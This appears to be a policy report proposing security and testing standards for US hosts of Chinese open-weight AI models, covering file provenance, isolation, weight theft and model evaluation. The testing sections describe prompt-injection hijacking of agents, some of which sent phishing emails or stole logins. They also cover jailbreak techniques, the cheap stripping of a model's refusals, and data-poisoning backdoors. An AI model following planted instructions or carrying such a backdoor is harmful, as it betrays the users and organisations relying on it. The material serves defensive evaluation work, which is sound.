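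Repositories can scan files and label their origin before anyone downloads them, but they can't monitor how people use their copies, so it would make sense to limit repositories' duties to the files. Leaving repositories out altogether would be a serious gap, because Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading one over a year, according to the summary of the House report in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

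Routers influence which host receives a request. 一色 (2026) points out in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも* that several companies may run the same model behind OpenRouter, which can switch between them depending on the customer's settings. A customer who chose a model because one host had tested it could end up using another host. The standard could require routers to name the host that handled each request, or to use only hosts that comply.

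### Small hosts and hosts abroad

A full evaluation costs about the same whether a host has ten customers or ten million, so a uniform requirement would favour Amazon over a start-up. But exempting small hosts would let anyone refused by a large one get the same model from a small one. A better way to help small hosts would be to let them rely on another organisation's published test, provided they run identical weights with the same safeguards.

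Drafters who still want an exemption could borrow from K3's licence, which counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates together. The November chip rule similarly adds up the computing capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the limit by splitting its business.

Remler's June wording applies to "US-based entities". This presumably includes an American cloud company's data centres in Frankfurt, though not explicitly. If it excluded them, a host could list an untested model in Germany and serve Americans from there. Including them would impose American requirements on a service that a German business buys in Germany, possibly on top of European ones. The chip rule is a precedent for applying American requirements abroad, as it covers data centres anywhere in the world.

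Foreign hosts that serve Americans are a larger gap. Moonshot, which is not based in the US, sells K3 through its own service. The June proposal would therefore impose duties on Amazon's version of K3, which need not send data to China, but not on Moonshot's, which might. Remler suggests that the Commerce Department could use a separate legal power to bar American firms from routing traffic to Chinese services. Without a restriction like this, a standard would make the safer way of using a Chinese model more expensive without limiting the riskier one.

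### When a retrained model counts as new

Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its Cursor coding tool, in March 2026 without disclosing that it was based on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Within hours, a developer found Kimi's name in an identifier in the tool's responses, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* (2026). An Anysphere executive then said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

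Anysphere used the same base for Composer 2.5 in May, but this time it said so from the start. 一色 reports that Anysphere used 85 per cent of the computation for that model on further training. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has since told the House committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

Whether Composer 2 counts as a Chinese model depends on the definition, and two American rules take very different approaches. The January 2025 export rule left a closed model built from published weights outside its controls if the additional training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. By percentage alone, Composer 2 would be well over the limit and count as a new model. It might still fall within the fixed limit, since the number of operations cannot be worked out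 from Anysphere's percentages. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in November 2026.

In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The order, which became public in October, sets no minimum amount of DeepSeek use for a product to be covered. It plainly covers an American product running on a retrained DeepSeek model, and it might also cover software whose programmers used DeepSeek to help write the code. Agencies can request exceptions, and DHS will review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

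Several of DHS's reasons fit retrained models poorly. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data it collects from account holders and flaws in its iPhone app. None of these applies when another company builds a copy of the weights into its own product. DHS also said the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. That concern could apply to a copy, but the research DHS cited was about the app.

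The amount of retraining is a poor guide to whether a model needs new tests. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes how an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. This was presumably a tiny fraction of the original training cost, but it made any earlier test of the model's refusals useless. A company could also do three-quarters of the training itself and still leave a backdoor in place, because ordinary coding exercises might never include the trigger.

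A standard could instead separate the record of a model's origin from the decision to retest it. The record would name the base model, even after extensive retraining. The House committees recommend a provenance standard and a list of the AI components in a product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Any change to the weights would require at least a short retest, and a full one if the results changed. Renaming a model would not require a retest if the host could show that the weights were the same.

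### Companies that use a model without hosting it

Anysphere sells Composer 2 to outside programmers, so a hosting standard could reasonably cover it. Airbnb and DoorDash, the other companies in the House investigation, use Chinese models inside their own businesses.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on the infrastructure of US-based providers. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny. Travellers use the assistant but don't choose or deploy the model. If Airbnb rents processors and installs Qwen itself, a hosting standard would treat Airbnb as a customer and have little direct effect on the assistant, even though an attacker who hijacked the assistant could harm many travellers.

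DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 for computing and serving. One of its internal code-review systems sends harder tasks to an American model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash already checks model files and treats a model's output as untrusted, so it may need outside protection less than a smaller company would. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. For businesses like these, the main benefit of a hosting standard would be published test results for the models they install.

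### What if users go elsewhere?

The main objection to a hosting standard is that people can download an open-weight model and run it outside any covered host. How much this matters depends partly on how much model use happens on covered hosts, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Routers publish the most detailed usage figures. Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models' share among American companies using the service was 58 per cent in July, 一色 reports. But Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) cautions that many businesses buy directly from developers or the big clouds, and these figures don't include their requests.

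Open-weight models' share of use depends heavily on how it is measured. On another router, run by Vercel, they processed 56 per cent of tokens in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, but accounted for only 14 per cent of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Neither measure is much of a guide to risk, since a single dangerous request may cost less than a cent.

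There is even less evidence about self-hosted use. Download counts are a weak measure of it, because one company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated system may download the same file every day and hardly run it. DoorDash's 25 model families are better evidence of what happens inside a business, but DoorDash is only one company.

Few people can run a model as large as K3 on their own hardware, but a customer can leave a covered host for one abroad. On a router, this may only require changing a setting. Vercel's figures suggest that customers move quickly when they find a better price. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Keeping the same model and changing only the host would presumably be easier.

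This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the objection. Suppose that out of 100 risky uses of a model, 60 pass through covered hosts and 40 happen elsewhere. When the standard takes effect, a quarter of the 60, or 15, leave the covered hosts. The hosts' safeguards stop 80 per cent of the remaining 45, or 36. The other 64 go ahead: the 40 that were never covered, the 15 that left and the 9 that got past the safeguards.

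The calculation is:

prevented uses = 100 × share through covered hosts × (1 − share that leaves) × share that safeguards stop

| Share of covered uses that leaves | Uses still on covered hosts | Uses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 48 |
| 10% | 54 | 43 |
| 25% | 45 | 36 |
| 50% | 30 | 24 |
| 75% | 15 | 12 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Stricter safeguards don't always prevent more risky uses. If they stopped 95 per cent of risky uses but drove 40 per cent away, the hosts would prevent about 34 uses, slightly fewer than before. People may also leave after a safeguard blocks them, so the share that leaves has to include those people.

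The figure of 36 overstates the standard's benefit, because hosts already have some safeguards. If these would have stopped 18 of the original 60 uses (30 per cent), the standard prevents only 18 more. The standard could also do harm, because users who leave escape the old safeguards as well as the new ones. With these numbers, hosts would prevent fewer risky uses than without the standard if more than 62.5 per cent of the covered uses moved elsewhere.

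The example also treats all risky uses as equally serious, though the most dangerous users are probably the most willing to leave American hosts. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. An attacker with those skills could probably run the model privately or use a host outside the United States.

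The objection is weaker when the aim is to protect customers. A business that wants its email assistant to resist hijacking benefits from a tested model and has little reason to leave unless the testing makes the service much more expensive or delays new models for months.

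## Securing the model files and the hosting environment

A host can block some attacks without knowing how a model behaves. It can check that the files came from the developer, refuse files that run code, and limit what a running model can access. These requirements should be the easiest part of a baseline to agree on, because they apply equally to Chinese and American models and most of them already appear in general security catalogues. They mainly suit hosts that run models, though a repository could meet the file requirements.

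### Checking the files on arrival

An attacker can upload an altered model to a repository under a name that resembles the real developer's. The host should therefore start from the developer's website, follow its link to the official account, and record which version it downloaded and when. An assessor can ask to see that record.

Next, the host checks that it received the files the developer published. It calculates a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint of the contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. If the host's hash matches the developer's, nobody altered the file on the way. At one gigabyte per second, hashing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about 26 minutes, so the host can repeat the check whenever it copies the model to new machines, saving the results as evidence.

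However, an intruder who controls a repository account can replace both the file and the hash beside it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A digital signature gives better protection because the developer signs the hash with a secret key kept elsewhere, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If a developer doesn't sign its files, the host can compare hashes from two independent sources and record that the model was unsigned.

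The cryptography behind signatures may weaken over time. In December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts equally calm, though they advised businesses to adopt newer algorithms quickly. A standard should therefore refer to NIST's current list of approved algorithms and enable hosts to replace old signatures.

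Hosts may also change a model before serving it, for example by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation) so that the model fits on fewer processors. The new file has a different hash, so the developer's signature no longer covers it. The host should keep the original, record how it made the conversion, and sign the new file itself. Otherwise the check on arrival offers no assurance about the file the host runs for customers.

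### Safe formats and scans

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, for example, rebuilds stored data by running instructions in the file, so just loading a malicious model can give an attacker access to the machine. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how they fit together. A baseline should accept only such formats, or require hosts to convert other files on an isolated machine. An assessor can test the rule by submitting a pickle file with a harmless instruction and checking that the host rejects it.

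Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't remove every risk, because developers of unusual models often supply their own code for running them. The host should review that code as it would any other outside software.

Scanning checks incoming files for known malware. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the National Security Agency and six other American and allied agencies, recommends inspecting an imported model in a separate secure zone before running it, using scanners made for AI files "if and when available". A baseline could also require a person to review any file the scanner marks as suspicious before customers can deploy it. The scan reports and the reviewer's decisions would be evidence of compliance. Scans don't find backdoors in a model's weights, because these backdoors consist of ordinary-looking numbers.

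The food delivery company DoorDash already takes several of these measures. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash told the House committees it validates model files with hashes, permits only secure formats, and relies on "overlapping guardrails". If a delivery company can do this, Amazon and Microsoft can too. But this is DoorDash's own account to a congressional investigation, and it doesn't establish how well the checks work. A smaller business might not have the engineers to run them, which is a good reason to make hosts run them once for all their customers.

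### Isolating the model and limiting its tools

When customers share a model, one might see another's data, for instance because the serving software left part of an earlier request in memory. The host should separate each customer's stored requests and clear shared memory between uses. To check this, a tester can open two accounts, enter a unique phrase through one, and try to retrieve it through the other.

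Network isolation protects against malicious code that got past the scans, because such code usually needs to contact its author to send out stolen data or receive instructions. The agencies' 2024 guidance recommends running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, which separate them from the rest of the system, and using firewalls that allow only listed connections. An assessor can test this by trying to reach an unlisted address from inside the model's environment, which should fail and raise an alert. This test would also give customers a reason to believe a host that promises Moonshot can't see their requests to K3.

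Isolation is harder inside the machines that run the largest models, which use many processors exchanging data over fast internal links. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that these links lack points where security tools could inspect the traffic. It covers data centres where a single company trains its own models, but a host that spreads K3 across many processors probably has the same problem. The safest arrangement is to dedicate each group of linked processors to one model service and isolate the group as a whole.

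The Foundation also warns about the small controllers that administrators use to restart servers or replace their basic software. An intruder who reached them could take over one server after another. The Foundation recommends treating the network that connects these controllers as among the most sensitive in the building, so a baseline should require hosts to keep it separate from customers' traffic.

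Agents need limits on their tools as well. If an agent can send email to anyone, an attacker who hijacks it can too. The host can give each tool only the permissions it needs, block internet access for tools that run code, and require a person's approval for irreversible actions. These limits still work when the model fails. For example, an assistant that can email only known addresses can't forward invoices to a thief's new address, even if it follows an attacker's hidden instructions. A tester can verify the limits by sending a forbidden command directly to the tool, without having to trick a model. But customers choose the permissions for tools they connect themselves, so the host can only set cautious defaults for those tools.

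### Logs and patches

An employee or intruder who replaces a model's files will want to hide the change. The host should log who opened, copied or replaced the weights, who changed the settings, and which version answered requests at any given time. RAND, a think tank, lists backup storage that nobody can alter among its baseline controls for AI systems, and mentions logs in particular. An assessor can make a harmless change to a setting, then check that the log records it and that an administrator can't delete the entry.

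The agencies' guidance recommends recording a model's inputs and outputs, but it is for organisations that run AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. A public host that did this would be recording other companies' data, sometimes despite a contractual promise not to keep any. A baseline could require every host to keep access logs and address the storage of customers' requests in its rules on misuse.

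The software that loads the weights and handles requests has bugs. In the worst case, an attacker could take over the machine by sending a specially written request. Hosts should keep a list of the software they run, including processor firmware, and install security fixes by a deadline. An assessor can compare that list with public notices of flaws.

Patching quickly carries some risk, because a new version of the serving software can slightly change a model's answers. The agencies recommend a full evaluation when an organisation updates the model itself, and the ability to return quickly to the last version that worked. For an urgent patch to the serving software, a short automated check is probably enough. Hosts should return to the old version only temporarily, since doing so restores the vulnerability that the patch fixed.

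### Telling customers about flaws

A cloud host can fix a flaw in its own service without telling anyone, which leaves customers unable to find out whether somebody read their data before the fix. A company whose customers install its software themselves has to tell them about a flaw, or they won't install the fix.

A baseline could require each host to publish an address for reporting flaws and to permit good-faith testing, which Amazon's AI policy doesn't clearly do. After fixing a serious flaw, the host would tell affected customers when the flaw began, which models it affected and whether the host found signs of an attack. These notices could use the Common Security Advisory Framework, a machine-readable format that the agencies prefer for hardware makers' notices.

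A flaw in the code supplied with a model affects every company that hosts the model. If Fireworks found one in Moonshot's K3, it would need to warn Amazon before publishing the details. It would ordinarily warn Moonshot too, but Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. If those rules cover models, the Chinese government could learn of the flaw before most American hosts had fixed it. The host that finds a flaw should probably warn other American hosts first, then tell the developer after those hosts have had a few days to protect themselves.

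### Protecting closed weights from theft

Publicly available weights don't need protection from theft, but a customer's own version might. If a bank trains K3 further on its internal documents, someone who steals the resulting model could recover some of that material. The host should encrypt such files and restrict access to them.

Leading closed models attract more capable thieves. Lohn (2026) argued in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's motive to steal AI models is growing because the best ones now give an advantage in hacking. He added that Anthropic did not let outsiders try Mythos freely, which gives a foreign government another reason to want a copy.

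The 2024 guidance recommends encrypting the weights, keeping the keys in separate tamper-resistant hardware, and storing the model in an isolated zone. It also recommends requiring two people to approve access, so that a bribed or careless administrator can't copy the weights alone. RAND's controls include secure enclaves, which protect data while a processor is using it. An assessor can test the two-person rule by asking one administrator to try to export the weights.

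Limiting the rate of outgoing data also helps, because weights are much larger than text. Copying a file the size of K3 takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 14 days at 10 megabits per second. The slower connection could still carry about 300,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token. A host could therefore slow a thief considerably with little effect on customers. The limit has to cover all the machines together, or the thief could copy a different part of the file from each one.

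These protections shouldn't be equally strict for every closed model. RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. A sensible minimum might be the third level, which aims to stop organised criminals and insiders, with higher levels for models that have dangerous capabilities. Requiring the highest level for every closed model would be expensive and would protect many models that no government would try to steal.

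Even perfect security for the model files doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers to train its own. The NSA's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September, describes how Chinese developers collected billions of tokens this way. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Some requests went through cloud providers and through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies want developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries to compare what they see, since each company sees only part of a campaign.

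Some of the agencies' advice would fit badly in a hosting standard. They recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. Providers can also move these users to a less capable model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If the suspicion were wrong, a paying customer would receive worse answers and not know why. A host that secretly swaps models also can't honestly guarantee which model a customer is using. Blocking the account would be better for wrongly suspected customers, who could then complain, but it would alert real distillers.

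### What an AI bill of materials would list

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee proposed an equivalent for AI. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that tracing a model through other products is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, and that replacing a model can take months. A bill of materials would at least let a company find out where it uses a model.

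For a hosted model, a useful list would contain roughly the following.

| Entry | Contents | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Version and hash of the weights in use | Compare the hash with the host's copy |
| Ancestry | Every earlier model that the developer built on | Compare the weights with those of a suspected base model |
| Training | Main datasets, including other models' answers | Mostly by trusting the developer |
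| Changes | Further training, quantisation and format conversion | Inspect signed records from whoever made each change |
| Software | Serving software, supplied code and tools, with versions | Inspect the host's systems |
| Operation | Company that runs the model, and the country | Check contracts and network records |

Hosts would need to update the bill of materials whenever they changed the model, such as by quantising the weights, because an outdated one is little help.

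The list won't show what its author leaves out. Anysphere didn't disclose that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, and a rule requiring disclosure would have helped only if Anysphere had followed it. An assessor with both sets of weights could sometimes detect such an omission, because further training usually leaves many weights close to their old values. Comparing weights wouldn't detect distillation, because the two models' weights are unrelated. If the agencies are right about K3, an accurate list would name Claude Fable 5 as a source of training data, but it would appear there only if Moonshot admitted using it.

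An accurate list doesn't make a model safe, either. A customer can know that a developer trained a model on public code without knowing whether somebody planted a backdoor in that code. The list is most useful after someone finds a problem, when every host and customer needs to know quickly whether they have the affected model.

### Existing standards and their gaps

Drafters can take many of these controls from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal systems. The control numbers below come from that catalogue.

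| Requirement | Closest controls in SP 800-53 | What a rule for models should add |
|---|---|---|
| Source and integrity | SR-4 (provenance), SI-7 (integrity), CM-14 (signed components) | Records and new signatures for converted weights |
| Formats and scans | SI-3 (malicious code) | A ban on weight files that run code |
| Isolation | SC-7 (boundaries), SC-4 (shared resources) | Separation of customers' data in processor memory |
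| Tools | AC-6 (least privilege) | Permissions for the agent, separate from its user's |
| Logs | AU-2 (events), AU-9 (protection of logs) | A record of which model version answered |
| Patches and disclosure | SI-2 (fixing flaws), RA-5(11) (public reporting) | Notices about flaws the host has already fixed |
| Theft | SC-28 (stored data), AC-3(2) (two-person approval) | Weights as a named critical asset, and limits on outgoing data |

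FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal agencies, draws its requirements from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. Its approval is good evidence that a host secures its buildings, controls staff access, encrypts data and handles ordinary incidents properly, so a baseline shouldn't make hosts prove these things again. But the approval covers a service, and doesn't show whether the host checked the files of a model it added last week.

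Commercial certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 also apply only to the systems that the company seeking them chooses to include, so a customer should check that they cover the machines that run the models.

The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion about training centres. It found that many existing controls remain essential, but that the usual standards don't treat weights as critical data and lack shared terms for incidents such as weight theft. It recommends starting with SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, which adapts those controls to a particular use.

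NIST is developing overlays for AI, and its 2025 outline proposed separate ones for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. A company that hosts other developers' models fits none of these exactly, so it would have to combine parts of several. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, may be a better starting point because it divides duties among cloud providers, model providers, application companies and customers. That division would help when Microsoft sells a model that Fireworks runs.

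The agencies' 2024 guidance is the closest match for the technical steps, but it excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others, as most cloud customers do. It also tells deployers to obtain an analysis of likely attacks from the model's main developer. Amazon could ask Moonshot for one as part of its contract. A host that downloaded an open model without a contract would have to write its own.

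### The cost for small hosts

Checking hashes, refusing unsafe formats and keeping records are cheap because software can automate most of these tasks. A small host can also avoid some of the most expensive controls by renting machines from a certified cloud company. RAND's controls for companies with their own premises include guards, biometric entry systems and 90 days of camera and access records. A start-up that rents processors from Amazon can rely on Amazon's evidence for all of these controls.

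The host still has to isolate its customers, patch its software and respond to attacks at night. If this work cost $200,000 a year, to use an invented figure, it would take 10 per cent of revenue for a host that earns $2 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one that earns $1 billion. Two-person approval is also awkward for a company with three engineers, since they may not all be available.

Exempting small hosts from file checks or isolation would be a mistake, because a malicious model can harm their customers just as badly. There is more room for savings in the theft rules, since many small hosts serve only open-weight models and wouldn't need an expensive vault unless customers brought private versions. Hosts that hold customers' private weights could rent encrypted storage and key management from a larger cloud company.

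A public register of verified hashes would save small hosts work. NIST or an industry body could confirm the source of each major release once and publish its hash, and a small host would then only have to check that its copy matches. But the register would be a target, since an attacker who changed an entry could mislead every host that relied on it. Its operator would need to sign each entry and let other organisations keep full copies of the register so they could notice changes.

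## Testing a model before it is offered to customers

A host can check Kimi K3's files to confirm that it has the model Moonshot published, but someone has to run the model and grade its answers to learn how it behaves. The tests proposed for hosted models cover jailbreaks, prompt injection and agent hijacking, the security of the code a model writes, backdoors, and ideological bias. Testers can measure resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking reasonably well, but they are much worse at finding backdoors. People disagree about whether bias belongs in a security standard.

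### Who has published results

Chinese developers seldom publish their own safety tests, so a host can rarely save money by relying on them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested more models privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

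Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests explains part of the difference. On a well-known public programming benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a benchmark CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek's model scored badly. These were tests of ability, but a developer could be just as selective in reporting its own jailbreak results.

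CAISI's evaluations are the best public alternative. It tested Kimi K3 together with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. But its main findings on these four sets of models do not cover backdoors or the security of generated code, and most also omit other tests.

| Models and date | American models compared | Refusals and jailbreaks | Agent hijacking | Ideological bias |
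|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The leading models for hacking | Only whether it refused hacking tasks | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini; Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss; Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

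### Jailbreaks and refusals

To test refusals, a tester sends the model requests it should turn down, then sends them again with a jailbreak added. Another AI model usually grades the answers, because people would take too long to read them all. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The testers tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, picked the one that worked best against each model, and counted how often the model fully complied. They also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless.

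GLM-5.2 refused most of the hacking requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded the biology answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one.

The refusals seem to have depended heavily on the stated purpose. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in browser software, without an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused within the limit of 300 messages. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting similar work either, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

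Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August after two extra weeks of safety testing. The model still did not refuse any of the hacking tasks in a test by the security firm Irregular. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that Anthropic bypassed the model's safeguards with relatively simple techniques.

A good score on a refusal test means that a model refuses people who say they intend harm, but it is weak evidence of how the model responds to people who intend harm but don't say so. A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything, so testers should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count the needless refusals.

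The most widely quoted jailbreak figures are out of date. They come from September 2025, when CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Microsoft was selling that version at the time. The Chinese safety company Fangcun AI has since found that DeepSeek 4.1 is much safer than its predecessors and approaches leading closed models in several areas, according to *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* in Global Times. The newspaper is state-run, so the claim needs confirmation from another source. But GLM-5.2's results make it plausible that the 2025 figures exaggerate how weak newer Chinese models are.

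### Prompt injection and agent hijacking

In a hijacking test, the tester gives an agent an ordinary job, such as summarising a mailbox, and hides an attacker's instruction in the material. The agent fails if it carries out that instruction. CAISI built a simulated office for this purpose and hid instructions for four malicious tasks in its emails, calendar events and documents.

CAISI chose from 31 publicly known attacks. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, it picked the most effective attack on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. An attack can come out best partly by luck, so reporting its score from the first set would exaggerate how well it works.

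None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps devising new attacks tailored to one model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This comparison was narrower, since it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs.

GLM-5.2 did almost as well as possible against the public hijacking attacks. It did far better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025, when agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, some of the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or stole login details. Remler may still be right that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing a full set of security standards, as he wrote in his August essay.

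A low hijacking rate can be misleading for two reasons. A developer can train its model to resist well-known attacks without making it much better at resisting new ones. A weak model may also have a low rate because it can't finish the attacker's task. CAISI reduces this second problem by also recording partly completed tasks. Testers should also check that the agent still does the user's job, because an agent can avoid hijacking by ignoring every email.

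Test results also depend on which tools the agent can use. An agent that resists a hidden instruction to forward an email might still follow one to change a line of code. A host can test the agent with the tools it supplies, but customers who connect their own payment system need to test the agent with that system themselves.

### The security of generated code

To test code security, a tester asks a model to write programs that are easy to get wrong, such as a login page, and checks them for known types of flaw. Automated scanners are cheap, but they miss flaws caused by how parts of a program interact and flag some safe code. Experts can read a sample of the programs to estimate how often the scanner is wrong. The score is the share of programs with at least one serious flaw. A pass would mean that the model seldom makes these mistakes on similar tasks, but customers would still need to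 review its code.

In 2025, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 coding tasks with and without details that the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive, such as a client in Tibet. The details had no bearing on the code, but they raised the likelihood of severe flaws by as much as half, as Remler notes in Just Security. In the worst case, CrowdStrike found that the share of programs with such flaws rose from 19 per cent to about 27 per cent.

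Severe flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the programs without any mention of politics, and that figure matters to far more customers than the increase, which attracted most of the attention. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. One possible explanation was an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the party's line.

R1 dates from January 2025, and its successors may not behave the same way. A host could check by repeating the comparison, changing only the client's country, industry or politics. It would need about 400 programs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 per cent.

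### Backdoors

Guessing a backdoor's trigger is rarely practical. Suppose the trigger is a two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are 2.5 billion possible phrases, so a host that tested 1,000 a second would need 29 days to try them all. A three-word phrase would take almost 4,000 years.

Planting a backdoor may be much easier than finding one. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in a model's training data were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models had trained on far more text. The researchers didn't know whether this would hold for much larger models or more harmful behaviour.

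If a few hundred pages of training data are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker who can get them into the data may not need any help from the developer. This possibility weakens the case for checking only Chinese models for backdoors, though a government that controls a developer could plant one more reliably by choosing the training data.

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for backdoors that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Models with backdoors tend to memorise some of the poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts memorised text and checks whether any of it has an unusual effect on the model's internal calculations. This requires access to the model's weights, so a host could scan Kimi K3, but a customer of a closed model would have to rely on its developer.

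The scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output. It might miss a backdoor that weakened code in a different way each time. Microsoft tried it on models with up to 14 billion weights, and K3 has 200 times as many.

A clean scan shows only that the host looked for certain kinds of backdoor and found none. No current test can establish that a model is free of backdoors, so a host that advertised its model that way would be overclaiming. Hosts could make scan results more useful by publishing the method and how many planted backdoors it detected. An assessor could also plant a harmless backdoor in a small model and ask the host to find it.

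### How many trials are enough?

A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still have a true failure rate above zero. If each request has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent, or about 100 failures in 10,000 similar requests.

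For any number of trials n without a failure, the upper limit is:

highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in 10,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

CAISI's hacking test has 30 requests, which is enough to distinguish a model that complies with 94 per cent of them from one that complies with 8 per cent, but too few to show that a model almost never complies.

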